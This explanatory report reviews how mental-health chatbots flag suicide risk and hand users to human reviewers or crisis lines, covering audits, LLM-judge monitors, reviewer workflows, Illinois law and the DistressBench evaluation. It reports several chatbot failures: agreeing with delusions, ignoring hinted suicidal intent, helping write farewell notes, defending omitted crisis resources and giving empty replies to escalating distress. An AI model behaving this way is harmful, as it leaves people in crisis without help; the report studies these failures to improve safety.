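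Reading a random sample of the unmarked conversations would have helped, within limits. If psychologists read 1,000 of them and found no risk, the true rate could still be about 0.3% by the calculation used above for Woebot, which would be nearly 60 in 19,200 conversations.

The 0.38% failure rate is also lower because its denominator includes conversations without risk, which cannot be failures. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 marked conversations. Excluding those, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. This assumes that the 456 conversations caught by both the judge and the classifier were all risky, which no psychologist checked.

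For a service with human reviewers, the 80 conversations that the classifier missed matter more than the three without a crisis number. On the same assumption, the classifier missed 15% of the risky conversations that the judge had marked, or more if some of the 456 were false alarms. If Slingshot had employed reviewers and sent them only the conversations the classifier flagged, they would have seen none of the 80. Also sending them every conversation in which the chatbot gave out a crisis number would have been a simple way to add 77 of the 80.

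The audit did not measure false positives. It reports how many of the judge's marks the classifier matched but not how many conversations the classifier flagged in total, so the classifier's specificity and positive predictive value are unknown. Stamatis and colleagues studied missed cases because those are the most worrying clinically, and they argue that a false alarm does less harm in a chatbot than in a clinic, where it can lead to an unnecessary hospital stay. Yet in their instructions to the judge, they call false positives "deeply harmful" because a wrongly flagged user may feel misunderstood and lose trust. A false flag could do more harm if it were sent to a reviewer or a relative than if it only triggered a banner.

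Four of the audit's six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, finds the results reassuring, but he isn't independent either. La Gaceta's *Ash, la primera IA pensada para cuidar la salud mental* named him in 2025 as a member of the company's clinical committee. The audit is still better evidence than most companies have published, and it includes enough detail for readers to find its weak points. An outside team with access to the unmarked conversations could resolve several of them.

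### Tests against clinicians' ratings

Researchers without access to real conversations have to use invented ones. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tested a monitor called ASTRA on 100 conversations written by clinicians. ASTRA uses a version of GPT-5 to read a whole conversation and look for eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. The clinicians made about half the problems subtle, for example by having a user describe life as pointless.

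ASTRA's sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 depending on the category. It was lowest for rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the chatbot, in the second of two rounds of testing. ASTRA caught every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, including subtle ones. But over both rounds it caught only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to those signs. In the Therabot trial, staff looked for harmful replies by reading everything. A service that relied on ASTRA instead might miss about a quarter of the bad responses to self-harm.

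ASTRA's perfect result on users' self-harm comes from a small test, and the 95% confidence intervals allow for a sensitivity as low as 0.84 and a specificity as low as 0.95. If 1% of conversations were risky, about five in six flags would be false at that specificity, even if ASTRA caught every risky conversation. Szoke does not consider it ready for use with real people. The paper compares a monitor like this to a smoke detector, which might reasonably err towards false alarms as long as someone has the resources to respond.

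The verdict of an LLM judge such as ASTRA is hard to inspect. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a set of written rules for checking whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable. Deciding whether a human should see a conversation is a different task, but it involves the same choice between rules and a judge.

Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the rules, one of which requires a reply to someone in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. A language model answers 15 factual questions about the exchange, a text search looks for 988 or 911, and ordinary code uses the results to work out which rules the reply breaks. For the comparison, the same model read the rules and judged the replies directly.

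The trainees had also rated 94 of the exchanges. In 81 of them, they saw no need for a crisis resource beyond those in the reply. The rules raised a false crisis alarm in 39 of these 81 (48.1%) and the judge in 23 (28.4%). Each missed two of the 13 replies that lacked a necessary crisis resource, a sample too small to compare them on missed cases.

The judge therefore raised fewer false alarms, but it sometimes called for a crisis resource that the reply already contained. In a larger set of 294 exchanges, 65 replies already contained 988 or 911, and the judge marked 55 of them as still needing a crisis resource. Yet when the researchers used the same model only to check whether those 55 replies contained one, it found one in 54. The rules' mistakes are easier to fix because a developer can trace each one to a particular rule or a wrong answer to one of the factual questions.

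If the language model could not determine a fact, the system assumed the more dangerous answer. On 500 borderline health prompts, this left only 56 replies unchanged. The system blocked 80 and added a line recommending professional help to the other 364. Lyu and colleagues calculated that if a human had reviewed every conversation with an undetermined fact, reviewers would have received 431 of the 500. The prompts came from a collection designed to provoke overcaution, so reviewers would probably receive a smaller share of ordinary conversations. Even so, asking a human whenever the software is unsure does little to reduce the reading if the software is usually unsure. Lyu and colleagues say that their system is not ready for use.

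### Asking the user before escalating

When a risk is ambiguous, a chatbot can question the user before escalating. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the company Sword Health that does this. As with Ash, a small model flags messages and a larger one checks the flags, but here the small model reads each message along with the whole conversation before it. The larger model clears cases such as figures of speech and past events with no sign of present risk. If it confirms a risk, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt. For an ambiguous signal, the instructions are to ask the user to clarify before escalating.

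In this design, escalating means that the chatbot gives a firmer safety response with crisis resources, without bringing in a human. A service with reviewers could ask the same question before alerting one. In the base-rate example, 95 of the 590 flags were real. If 80% of the users at risk confirmed it when the chatbot asked, and 5% of the others gave an answer that sounded like a yes, the reviewer would receive about 101 flags, 76 of them real. The reviewer would not see the other 19 people at risk, because they did not confirm it when asked.

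Given what Insel says about denial, 19 might be optimistic. A service could reduce the loss by waiting and watching after a "no" instead of closing the case. Closing it is risky, as in Wysa, where users could leave the crisis procedure with one tap on "You misunderstood". Asking the question also takes time, which matters if the user stops replying.

Sword Health's researchers tested their safety system on 662 conversations with simulated patients, and five psychologists rated the results without knowing which chatbots had the system. Its sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity 0.85. About three-quarters of the test conversations contained risk. If only 1% of conversations contained risk, about 6% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The system usually flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists, but some flags came much later, so the average delay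 was 1.9 turns.

In tests with simulated patients, switching on the safety system raised the estimated chance that psychologists would approve of the chatbot's response to risk from 63% to 88% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 88% for Qwen, an openly available model. The main results are for the whole design, so they do not separate the effect of the clarifying question from that of the other instructions. Researchers could measure the question's effect by keeping the detector the same and having the chatbot ask the question in a random half of the ambiguous cases. They would also need to count how many users at risk denied being at risk.

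### Risks without an explicit statement

In Verily's simulated data, 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, which makes them the easiest kind to detect. People often hint at the risk instead, and may not use any alarming words. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* describes a test in which Stanford researchers told a mental-health chatbot about losing a job and then asked it a factual question. Each sentence was harmless alone, but together they suggested suicidal thinking. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job and answered the question.

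The therapy company Talkspace has since trained its own chatbot on thousands of risk scenarios, including that question, according to the same article. This should help with similar questions, but the original is no longer a good test, because the chatbot may have learned that example without learning to recognise other hints.

Users may also invent a private code. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the message, but the chatbot used the earlier explanation to interpret it and gave crisis resources. A reviewer who saw only the later message would not have understood it either, so reviewers need to see the earlier conversation along with a flagged message.

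Delusions are even harder to detect because people usually state them as facts, often calmly, and the software cannot check whether a user's neighbours really are watching them. The chatbot's replies can also strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it. Ash's classifier reads only the user's text, so it would miss those replies even if Slingshot trained it to detect delusions. The audit did not cover delusions or mania, and ASTRA has no category for them. Verily's filter does screen for psychosis, but its test used only single simulated messages, which cannot show a belief growing stronger over weeks of conversation.

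A slow decline may never produce a message worth flagging. Laura Reiley told NPR that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, complained of poor sleep and anxiety in the autumn of 2024 and first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving. Sophie was far more explicit with ChatGPT, but another user might tell a chatbot only what she told her parents. Any one of those remarks could come from thousands of people who are in no danger.

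To notice the change, software would have to compare a user's recent sessions with older ones. Ash's closer monitoring stops when the session ends. The judge in Slingshot's audit could read earlier sessions as background, but was instructed to mark a conversation only for what that conversation contained. Sword Health's system still performed well in longer conversations but did not track users from one conversation to the next. Areias and colleagues list such tracking as future work.

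Following users over time would also produce more false alarms. If a detector has a specificity of 99% for each conversation and its errors are independent, someone who is not at risk and talks to a chatbot once a day has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once in 30 days. The errors are probably not independent, because someone who habitually jokes about death will set off the detector repeatedly, while others never will. A system that compared each conversation with the user's usual way of talking could ignore the habitual joker and react when a cheerful user turned bleak, but it would have to keep a long record of people's most private conversations.

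## What reviewers do with a flagged conversation

After software flags a conversation, a person has to read it, decide whether the user is in danger and act, sometimes with little more than the transcript to go on. Lyra Health, which employers pay to provide mental health care for their staff, has a team that does this for its chatbot. Other companies have published more about how quickly their reviewers respond and what happens afterwards, but their figures come from services where a questionnaire or a message to a therapist triggered the flag, rather than a conversation with a chatbot.

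### Two sets of readers at Lyra

Lyra Health (2025) announced its AI guide in October 2025 as a pilot for people with mild or moderate problems such as burnout, stress and poor sleep. The company first offered it within its coaching programme, partly because, according to its *Building the Blueprint for AI-Enhanced Care* (2026), the programme already had screening and safety procedures. The guide's users are therefore probably at lower risk than the general public. Lyra also knows who they are, which helps a great deal if somebody has to phone them.

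According to Lyra Health's *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026), software checks conversations for stated or implied signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence, and sends those it flags to a care team that works around the clock. The team tries to calm the situation, manages the crisis and connects the person with follow-up care. The article does not explain whether the team joins the chat or phones the user, or what the chatbot does in the meantime.

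Lyra's coaches and other providers also read their clients' conversations with the guide, flagged or not, and software summarises the main themes for them. A coach might notice a slow decline that the software misses. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist could not see her chats with ChatGPT. But a summary can leave out an important sentence, and a coach who reads it before the next session may be days late.

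Lyra Health's coaches and the people who check its AI tools need different skills. The company describes its coaches as vetted and highly trained but does not say that they are licensed. To check the AI tools, it has advertised for a licensed therapist with experience in assessing risk, whose duties include monitoring safety and carrying out the escalation procedures for clients who use the tools.

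All of this comes from the company's own description. Its launch announcement and the two 2026 articles do not report how many conversations the software flags, how long users wait for a response or how they fare afterwards.

Togetherall has used human moderators for much longer. Members of its anonymous online community, founded in 2007, support one another without a chatbot. Togetherall's *AI in digital mental health* says that more than 50 licensed clinicians oversee the community around the clock. They watch for warning signs, contact members who seem to be at risk and work with crisis services when necessary. The company says that most members never need this and that it saves some members' lives, but gives no figures for either claim. Other members may respond to a worrying post before a clinician does, which is an advantage over Lyra's system, but they can also give bad advice, so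 the moderators have more to watch.

When Grow Therapy's software detects a possible safety risk in a client's conversation with the company's AI coach, it blocks the conversation and puts an alert in the online portal of the client's own therapist. The therapist then decides whether the client may use the coach again. Clients can hide conversations from their therapist in a private mode, but a flag there has the same effect. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* states that nobody monitors the chats in real time, although licensed clinicians routinely review them.

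The therapist knows the client, so they are better placed than a stranger to judge an ambiguous remark. But they may be asleep or with another patient when the alert arrives. Until they see it, the client can no longer talk to the chatbot and may not have heard from a human. Therabot's designers kept their chatbot talking in a crisis to avoid this gap. Lyra's round-the-clock team should also avoid it, if it responds as quickly as the company implies.

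### What reaches the reviewer's screen

Cerebral, an American telehealth company, has described this step in more detail. Its patients can send chat messages to their clinicians, and some ask for help in a crisis this way. The company built software to flag messages that might concern suicide, self-injury, domestic violence or violence towards others. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the software on all 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022.

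For each flag, a crisis specialist received a post in Slack, a workplace messaging program, with the patient's message, the time it was sent and a link to the patient's medical record. The specialist reviewed the message and pressed one of two buttons, "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". The system stored the answer so the company could measure the software's accuracy and retrain it.

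The median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist pressing a button was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that delay came from the software, which ran only once every ten minutes. After the post appeared, the specialist usually responded within about a minute. Before Cerebral introduced the system, responses took more than nine hours on average, according to an internal analysis. A few very late responses can raise an average well above the median, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

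These times end when the specialist sorts the message, so they do not show how long the patient waited for a call. In a minute, a specialist can read a message but not much of a medical record.

Cerebral's training data suggest that a reviewer who reads one message alone can miss signs of a coming crisis. Researchers collected 606 messages from patients who had reported a crisis, all sent in the week before it and all containing at least one phrase from a list of crisis terms. Trained labellers judged that 365 of the messages needed a specialist's attention and that the other 241, or 40%, did not. One of those 241 read, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything." Some of the others were probably harmless, but all came from people who had a crisis within a week.

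A reviewer who sees the earlier messages is more likely to notice this. A chatbot's logs could supply far more context than Cerebral's messages did, if the service shows them to the reviewer and allows time to read them. But a wrong label, like the one Common Sense Media found at Alongside, can lead the reviewer to skip the transcript.

### From closing a flag to sending help

A reviewer must establish whether the user is serious, is writing about themselves and is describing something happening now. The danger also depends on whether the user has a plan, intends to carry it out or has already acted. Users seldom say all this in a chat, so the reviewer often has to ask.

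Spring Health, which also provides mental health care through employers, has its users answer most of these questions before a reviewer gets involved. Anyone who reports on a depression questionnaire that they have thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead is then asked questions from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set used by clinicians. Users with a plan, intent or suicidal behaviour count as an immediate risk, and those with only suicidal thoughts count as a non-immediate risk. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next.

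The app shows both groups how to reach the company's crisis line and tells them to expect a call. The callers, whom the company calls care navigators, are licensed clinicians with master's degrees who work around the clock. Within 24 hours, they phone people at non-immediate risk. If nobody answers, they leave a voicemail and send an email. They may call again if the person's history suggests a risk of suicide.

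The navigator should call people at immediate risk within two hours. If they do not answer, the navigator leaves a message, sends an email and calls again 10 to 50 minutes later. After that, the navigator tries the person's emergency contact. If this also fails, or if the danger seems imminent, the navigator can ask the emergency services to send someone to the person's location for a welfare check. Users agree in advance that the company may do this.

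When someone does answer, the navigator helps them write a safety plan and book treatment. A safety plan typically lists the person's warning signs, things that help them cope and people they can contact. The navigator logs the event in a health record that the company's therapists share, and if the person already has a therapist there, the system notifies that therapist. The therapist can then follow up at the next appointment without making the person explain everything again.

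Clinicians who review flags from Tee, the chatbot Talkspace launched in June 2026, have a similar range of responses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that when Tee flags a risk, a clinician decides whether to intervene, and may schedule a therapy appointment, arrange emergency care or, in extreme cases, send the police to check on the user. Talkspace (2026) advertises "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians". Judging by the Chamber's account, this probably means that clinicians are available to respond to flags, not that they follow every conversation live.

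| Action | When a reviewer might choose it | How a service does it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the flag | The user was joking, or was writing about someone else who is safe | Cerebral's specialist marks the message "inappropriately flagged" |
| Watch | The remark is ambiguous and nothing suggests immediate danger | Lyra's coach can read the client's later chats |
| Message | The user may be at risk but does not answer the phone | Spring Health's navigator leaves a voicemail and sends an email |
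| Call | The user has suicidal thoughts and the reviewer needs to know more | Spring Health's navigator phones within 24 hours, or within two if the risk is immediate |
| Arrange care | The user is safe for now but needs treatment | Talkspace's clinician books a therapy appointment |
| Send help | The danger is imminent, or nobody can reach a user at immediate risk | Spring Health's navigator requests a welfare check |

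The mistakes at either end of the table are the most serious. Closing a flag wrongly may leave someone in danger, and the service may never find out. Sending the police to someone who was not in danger can frighten them and teach them to keep quiet next time. Calling first reduces both risks, but only if the service has the person's phone number and they answer.

### How many people answer, and does it help?

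Graupensperger and colleagues followed 6,131 people whom Spring Health had flagged for suicidal thoughts and who had not been in treatment there for at least six months. The navigators reached 49% of them within 24 hours (71% of those at immediate risk and 39% of the rest). The researchers also write that the team reaches most cases in under 30 minutes. That probably refers to the first contact attempt, since about half had not spoken to anyone after a day.

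A service that promises a human response to every flag may therefore fail to reach many of the users it flags. Spring Health had phone numbers and email addresses, and its users had joined a mental health programme through their employer, so a chatbot company that knows only a username would presumably reach a smaller share.

Over the next six months, the company flagged suicidal thoughts again in an estimated 17.0% of people the navigators had reached and 22.6% of those they had not. If the calls caused the whole difference, navigators would have to reach about 18 people to prevent one from being flagged again. People who spoke to a navigator also attended their first appointment about a week sooner, and 71.2% of them stayed in treatment, compared with 59.4% of those who did not.

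The calls may not have caused these differences. People who answer the phone may be more willing to accept help, or have a friend in the room who tells them to answer. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, initial risk and how much the person expected treatment to help, but they could not adjust for everything. The study also had no group that nobody tried to call. People the navigators failed to reach still got voicemails and emails, and 32% of those at non-immediate risk booked an appointment within three days. The study therefore compares people who answered with people who didn't, and it doesn't measure how much good a company would do by setting up a team.

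A trial could help answer this without withholding help from anyone. Spring Health could phone a random half of the people at non-immediate risk within two hours and the other half within the current 24 hours. This would test whether calling sooner helps, which matters to any company deciding whether to staff a team overnight.

The measure of success depended on people filling in another questionnaire, because Spring Health could not flag them again without one. Those who left treatment may have had suicidal thoughts that nobody recorded. More of the people the navigators had not reached left treatment, so this would tend to hide relapses in that group and could make the calls look less useful than they were. The researchers had no data on suicide attempts or deaths. All six work for Spring Health, which has a commercial interest in the result.

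Some of the benefit, if it is real, probably came from the navigators' ability to offer early appointments. Spring Health says it can arrange a first appointment in under two days, and the researchers estimate that earlier appointments accounted for 83% of the link between a call and staying in treatment. A chatbot company without therapists could make similar calls but might have nowhere to refer people afterwards.

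Talkspace (2023) reported that since 2019 its software had flagged about 32,000 members, roughly 20 a day, for signs of suicide or self-harm risk in messages to their human therapists. More than half of the flagged members who stayed in treatment improved. Without a comparison group, that figure is not evidence that the alerts helped. It also leaves out everyone who stopped treatment, some of whom may have left because they were doing badly.

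The company also cited a study in which its software matched a human expert's judgement with 83% accuracy. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector when risk is rare. If one message in ten showed risk, software that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

### Reviewers can agree and still be wrong

Researchers often check reviewers' judgement by having several people read the same conversation and counting how often they agree. Spring Health did this while developing VERA-MH, an automated test of how well chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six of the company's licensed clinicians rate 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Three clinicians read each conversation and rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it noticed the risk and whether it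 guided the user to human help. The ratings ran from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", with "not relevant" as a fourth choice.

The clinicians' agreement came to 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

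Three clinicians each rated five aspects of 90 conversations, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare. The two ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 16.96%. Random answers with the same mix of ratings would have differed about 72.25% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance was about 0.77, or 1 − (0.1696 / 0.7225).

The clinicians' agreement was good by the usual standards, helped by training together beforehand and getting feedback after every 30 conversations. But when two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time. They disagreed more often, in 34% of cases, about whether the chatbot had guided the user properly to human care, which is the part of the test closest to a reviewer's own decision about what should happen next.

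The psychologists in the Ash audit, who read conversations that its classifier had missed, agreed more often, in 332 of 343 cases (97%). Their task was simpler because they only had to decide whether a conversation showed risk. Most conversations did not, so the psychologists would often have agreed by chance. If each found risk in about 23% of the conversations, the share they finally confirmed, they would agree by chance about 64% of the time. Correcting for that gives an agreement score of about 0.9, which is still high.

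Neither result shows that the reviewers were right. Training reviewers together makes them more consistent, but it can also teach them the same mistakes. For example, if two reviewers have both learned to close a flag whenever the user denies wanting to die, they will agree on every such case and both be wrong about the users who were hiding that they did.

The VERA-MH study includes one comparison with a known answer, because its designers assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk. The clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level 72% of the time. Of the 208 ratings, 53 were too low and six were too high. Some of the mismatches may come from the simulation, because a language model told to play someone at high risk may not do it convincingly. But real people also conceal how much danger they are in, and a reviewer who sees only what they typed could underestimate their risk too.

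With real people, reviewers often can't tell even afterwards whether they judged the risk correctly. Someone they considered high risk may survive because the reviewer called, or because they were never going to act. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Joseph Franklin and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

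Those studies mostly tested one factor at a time and followed people for years, whereas a reviewer has the person's own words and needs to know about the next few hours. Reviewers may therefore predict better than Franklin's results suggest, but agreement between reviewers is not evidence that they do. The findings also suggest that a service should not ask its reviewers to predict which users will attempt suicide. It would be more realistic to ask them to find out what is happening and offer help that would be worth having even if the user was never going to attempt suicide. A phone call and an early appointment meet that standard better than an unannounced police visit.

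### False alarms and tired reviewers

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, which is known as alert fatigue. To decide in advance how many false alarms would be acceptable, Cerebral asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the company settled on 20. If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag any message with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being a crisis.

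In practice, the software did much better than that. About two-thirds of its flags were correct over the month, though the daily figure fell as low as 48%. The published error rates imply the team received roughly 800 flags in October 2022, or about 26 a day. That seems manageable, and the median response time of about a minute suggests the specialists were keeping up.

An earlier system at Waymark, a company that provides care to people on Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income Americans), applied fixed rules to patients' information and raised about 30 or more flags per appointment. According to a trial record from the University of California, San Francisco, the flags were uninformative and a trial of the system found no benefit. The record does not show that fatigue was the reason, and uninformative flags could fail to help even a reviewer who read every one carefully.

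Waymark later built a language-model system and improved it with feedback from the people who reviewed its alerts. The company published the results in *NEJM Catalyst* in February 2026, and AcademicJobs' *Waymark's AI Oracle Ushers in Proactive Population Health Era* summarises them. At first, 68% of 147 safety alerts were real and called for action. Clinical leaders repeatedly revised the model's instructions, and within 12 weeks the figure was over 95% of 203 alerts. The number of false alerts fell from about 47 to at most 10.

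This system screened notes written by Waymark's staff, not conversations with a chatbot. Care workers writing in a patient's notes have already decided what matters, and they usually put it plainly. Chatbot users joke, hint and change the subject, so their conversations would probably be harder to sort. A chatbot company would therefore be unlikely to see the same improvement in 12 weeks.

The result also leaves out cases the software missed, and reviewers' feedback can add to these. If reviewers wrongly mark a subtle case as a false alarm, the software may learn to ignore similar cases, and reviewers can't correct this because they see only the alerts they receive. Cerebral's policy partly guarded against this by requiring other staff to report any crisis they came across to the specialists, including those the software had missed, but most chatbots have no such staff.

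Reviewers' work will stay hard as software improves, because with fewer false alarms, a larger share of what they read is real distress. Spring Health gave the VERA-MH clinicians access to mental health support even though the users in the conversations were simulated. Those clinicians' agreement fell slightly, from 0.81 after the first 30 conversations to 0.77 after all 90. The drop could be chance, and the three sets of conversations involved different chatbots, so it is weak evidence that the clinicians were tiring. But each clinician read at most a few dozen conversations, with feedback along the way, and a reviewer on a crisis team may read that many in two shifts. A service could watch for strain by giving reviewers the same few test conversations at the start and end of a shift and comparing their decisions.

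### When the law requires a licensed professional

A therapy chatbot may be illegal in Illinois even if a licensed professional reviews its conversations. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and limits their use of AI to supporting work. If they use AI to record or transcribe sessions, they must tell the client in writing and get consent.

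The Act bars licensed professionals from using AI to communicate therapeutically with clients or make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Having a clinician read the flagged conversations, or even every conversation as the Therabot team did, would therefore not make a therapy chatbot legal in Illinois, because the chatbot would already have been talking to the client.

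The Act also bars professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this could cover software that flags suicidal thoughts for a therapist, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose of protecting clients. The Act exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so companies have an incentive to describe their chatbots as coaching or self-help. Whether that works would depend on what the chatbot does as well as what the company calls it, because the Act defines therapy to include services meant to improve someone's mental health.

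Federal regulators have considered a more permissive approach. In November 2025, the Digital Health Advisory Committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Its members considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, then versions with less clinical involvement. They favoured keeping clinicians involved and having a way to pass a user in crisis to a human. The committee only advises the FDA, so its views do not bind companies. It was willing to consider a prescribed chatbot with a clinician on call, but such a chatbot would still talk to patients in a way that Illinois reserves for licensed humans.

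## Handing a person in crisis to a crisis line

Most chatbots have no clinician on call, so they refer users who seem suicidal to an outside service. In the United States this is usually 988 or Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that answers text messages around the clock. For this to work, the chatbot has to recognise the risk and offer help, the user has to take up the offer, a counsellor has to answer, and the conversation has to help the user.

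Losses compound across the steps. If four in five people got through each step, only about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company can train its model to recognise risk and offer help, and can design the offer so that more people accept it, but it has little influence over how fast a crisis line answers. It may also never learn whether the user made contact.

### A number, a button or an introduction

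The simplest referral is a phone number, either in the chatbot's reply or in a banner like Ash's. The user has to leave the chat, call or text, wait, and repeat to a stranger what they just told the chatbot. A one-tap button starts the call or text for them, but they still have to wait and repeat themselves. With a warm handoff, they don't have to repeat themselves and only have to agree and keep talking.

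| Referral | What the user must do | Where it can fail | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Call or text, wait, explain | The user reads the number and does nothing | Most large chatbots; Woebot's list of helplines |
| One-tap button | Press, wait, explain | The user doesn't press it, or gives up waiting | Therabot's red button during its trial |
| Warm handoff | Agree and keep talking | No counsellor is free, or the user refuses to have the chat shared | No major general-purpose chatbot, as of February 2026 |

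*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares what the main AI companies had published by February 2026. It is a primer for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and civil society groups. In Claude, a detector for suicide and self-harm triggered a banner with crisis resources. ChatGPT gave a hotline and might suggest grounding exercises, which calm people by turning their attention to their surroundings. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect a user at high risk to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Grok shared crisis resources, but reportedly did so inconsistently. Meta left it to the developers who build on its Llama models to switch on banners or blocks, and DeepSeek had no published policy on self-harm.

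Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support instead of referring them elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI had raised the idea of connecting ChatGPT users to licensed therapists, but it apparently had not done so six months later. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature alerts a friend or relative, not a clinician.

There is some evidence that warm handoffs work better. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of adolescents with depression and anxiety in which those who got a personal introduction engaged more with care than those who got an electronic referral. But the study reported a correlation, and the patients who got an introduction may have been more willing to engage in the first place. It also took place in a children's clinic with mental health services on site, whereas a chatbot user has no therapist nearby.

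Ending the chat when the crisis line number appears is risky because a user who doesn't call then has nobody to talk to. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that such a response is not necessarily adequate by clinical standards, and the Therabot team had its chatbot continue the conversation for the same reason.

### How often chatbots offer the right help

In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots recognise and respond to a crisis. It ran 25 models through 718 invented conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors (19 of them, according to UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis to help*) wrote the user's messages.

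Each conversation had its own checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, such as naming 988 or suggesting a way to calm down. A language model drafted the checklists, and clinicians rewrote most of the items and weighted each one by its importance in that conversation. Three language models judged whether every reply met each item, and the majority decided. On a sample of 75 conversations, these judges agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the items by weight, and the median model met 71.4%.

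The best-known result of Rein and colleagues' test covers only the conversations in which a model met every checklist item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of those, the final reply missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinician had asked for. A reply that gave 988 but left out another service on the checklist would count as a miss. Press accounts describe the result more broadly. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, summarises it for TIME as chatbots that spot distress but often fail to refer users to resources. UA.News, retelling the TIME article, says that in about 35% of the conversations the models noticed the distress but offered no useful resources.

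To characterize these misses, the researchers had a language model label 200 of them and then checked its labels.

| What the 200 conversations contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
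| No route at all | 5.5% |

Models therefore rarely failed to mention human help at all. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% suggests that when a model fully recognised a crisis, it offered no route to a human about 2% of the time. It offered none in its final reply about 6% of the time. Models more often erred by giving generic advice, such as a suggestion to talk to someone, where the clinician wanted a specific service.

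More conversations fell short on recognition. Twenty-five models each went through the measure's 713 conversations three times, and they met every recognition item in 36,337 of the 53,475 attempts, or 68%. Not all of the other 32% were missed crises. Clinicians agreed on only 75% of the recognition items, partly because the instructions did not specify whether a reply must name the distress or can show understanding through its advice.

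Models may also miss a crisis when the user asks for help with a task. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the non-profit Transluce. In these, the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

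Models that recognise a crisis but don't offer the right resources do not seem to lack the ability. In a follow-up test, Rein and colleagues asked the models to choose the better of two replies: their own, and a clinician's that contained the item theirs had missed. The models chose the clinician's about 10% of the time. Yet when told which item to look for, the models could usually pick out the reply that contained it. Where the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations. Developers could probably change this through training, if they agreed with the clinicians about what a good reply contains.

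Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide, which is nearly the reverse of what safety would require. Rein and colleagues reached the model through an intermediary server and could not tell whose filter was responsible, so people using Anthropic's own app might not see this. The newer Fable 5.1 gave empty replies in 1.7% of attempts.

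Longer replies tended to meet more checklist items and so score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. A hotline counts toward the score wherever it appears in the reply, but a person in crisis may not read 700 words to find it.

### Why longer conversations score worse

Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one. Nearly all the conversations with several messages had exactly three, though UA.News describes the weaker results as coming from long conversations. Rein and colleagues say their comparison cannot identify the cause of the difference. The longer conversations may involve harder situations, or their checklists may require more.

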